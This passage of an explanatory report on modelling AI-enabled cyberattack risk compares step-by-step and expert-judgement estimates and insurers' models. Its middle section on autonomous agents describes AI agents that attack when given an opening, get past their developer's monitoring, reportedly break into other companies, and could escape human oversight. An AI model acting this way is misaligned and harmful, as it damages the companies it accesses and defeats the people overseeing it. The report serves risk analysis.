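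AI has now reached the performance on Cybench that the study treated as hypothetical, so the column for AI that solves every task is the better starting point for steps that rely on that benchmark. But that column is not an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that scores on many of the tests used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, which hid that Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks.

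AISI measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that pace, the length would grow about eightfold between October 2025, when the SaferAI team ran its latest simulations, and December 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the trend by May.

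Defences have also changed, but the study holds them constant. Its 11% and 14% are estimates of what better attackers would achieve against small companies with the defences of a few years ago.

### Adapting the model to an AI that acts on its own

All nine scenarios involve people who use AI to attack. For an AI that attacks without being told to, each of the four factors needs a new definition:

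| Factor | People using AI | An AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | gangs that choose this kind of attack | runs in which an agent has an opening and uses it |
| Attempts per attacker | limited by staff time | limited by the number of copies and how soon people shut them out |
| Probability of success | steps from break-in to locked data | steps from the agent's existing access to its own goal, including getting past its developer's monitoring |
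| Harm per success | ransom and recovery costs | whatever the agent's access allows it to damage |

The probability of success is the easiest to adapt. Suppose a company already lets an AI agent run commands on one of its computers. The agent can skip the steps of breaking in and running code. Multiplying the probabilities of the remaining seven steps gives 21% with the baseline figures, or 27% with those for late-2025 AI. A monitor that stops half of all attacks would lower the 27% to about 14%. These figures assume that the agent wants to steal and lock data. An agent that wanted only to read a file could skip several more steps and would succeed more often.

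The number of attackers is much harder to adapt. Police and security firms have some idea how many gangs exist, but the share of AI agents that attack when they have an opening depends on the model. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, it ranged from 12% to 82%. Asking experts may not help much. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that people tend to overrate recent, prominent failures, so an expert who had just read about the attack on Hugging Face might well overestimate how often agents attack.

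Estimating harm also needs a different approach, because rare, extreme losses can dominate the total. The study uses an average harm per success and does not model these losses separately, so it does not estimate how many successes would be catastrophic.

SaferAI plans to cover loss of control, in which an AI escapes human oversight, with a very different and more qualitative method.

### Narrow questions or one broad question

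A commenter on SaferAI's blog post argued that asking experts directly for the total yearly damage would work better than multiplying many narrow estimates. Unlike a model with fixed factors, experts who answer the broad question can take into account that a profitable attack attracts more attackers and that companies improve their defences when they lose too much money.

Jakub Krys, one of the study's authors, agreed that the fixed factors were probably its biggest drawback. But he said that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when answering a broad one. The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, the organisers' choice of model is hiding the disagreement. Nobody has yet settled the argument by comparing the SaferAI models with real incidents.

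A later study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), used both methods to estimate the risk from worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and destroy data. Halstead and Righetti surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters per round. They asked respondents to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop, within three months, the powerful attack code such worms need. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The step-by-step model and the direct questions both showed large increases in estimated damage.

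The respondents broadly agreed on the total risk but disagreed about its parts, such as how willing states would be to release a worm. In SaferAI's experience, however, experts agreed more easily on narrow questions. A forecaster should therefore ask about both the total risk and its parts, and look into any large gap between the answers. Halstead and Righetti's median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both predictions predate Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them too cautious.

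Broad questions can also produce answers that are hard to use. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 70% (1 − 0.95^24). They surely overlap, so the real chance could be much lower. Even a reliable figure would not show how many failed attempts to expect before a catastrophe, because the panel wasn't asked about attempts.

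### What insurers' models leave out

Insurers' models don't contain a success rate either, even though insurers have money at stake. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes the two main components of insurers' costs as frequency, the number of claims per policy, and severity, the average cost per claim. Two claims per 100 policies could come from ten attacks that succeed 20% of the time or from 1,000 that succeed 0.2% of the time. The insurer pays the same in both cases, but there are eight failed attacks to serve as warnings in the first case and 998 in the second.

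Some insurance models estimate the odds of a sudden worsening. In *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos*, CyberCube, which builds risk models for insurers, puts the chance of a loss ratio 10 points above plan at 25%, and of one 20 points above plan at 10%. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, so an insurer that collected $100 million and planned to pay out $60 million would have about a one-in-ten chance of paying $80 million. More attacks, a higher success rate or larger losses could each cause such an increase.

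A white paper on the website of the risk-modelling firm Moody's explains that insurers estimate individual losses from past claims but need a separate catastrophe model for losses that hit many customers at once. AI could increase those shared losses. Artemis, an insurance news site, reports that CyberCube wants such models to include the failure of an AI provider that many insured companies depend on.

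Losses caused by a company's own AI agents fit these models poorly. Most cyber policies are designed for security events, such as an intrusion. Carrier Management (2026) notes that an agent can cause a loss without one, by using access the company gave it. Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that some insurers began to rewrite their policies after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies. Many existing policies neither include nor exclude such losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* warns that insurers may therefore have to pay for losses they never priced.
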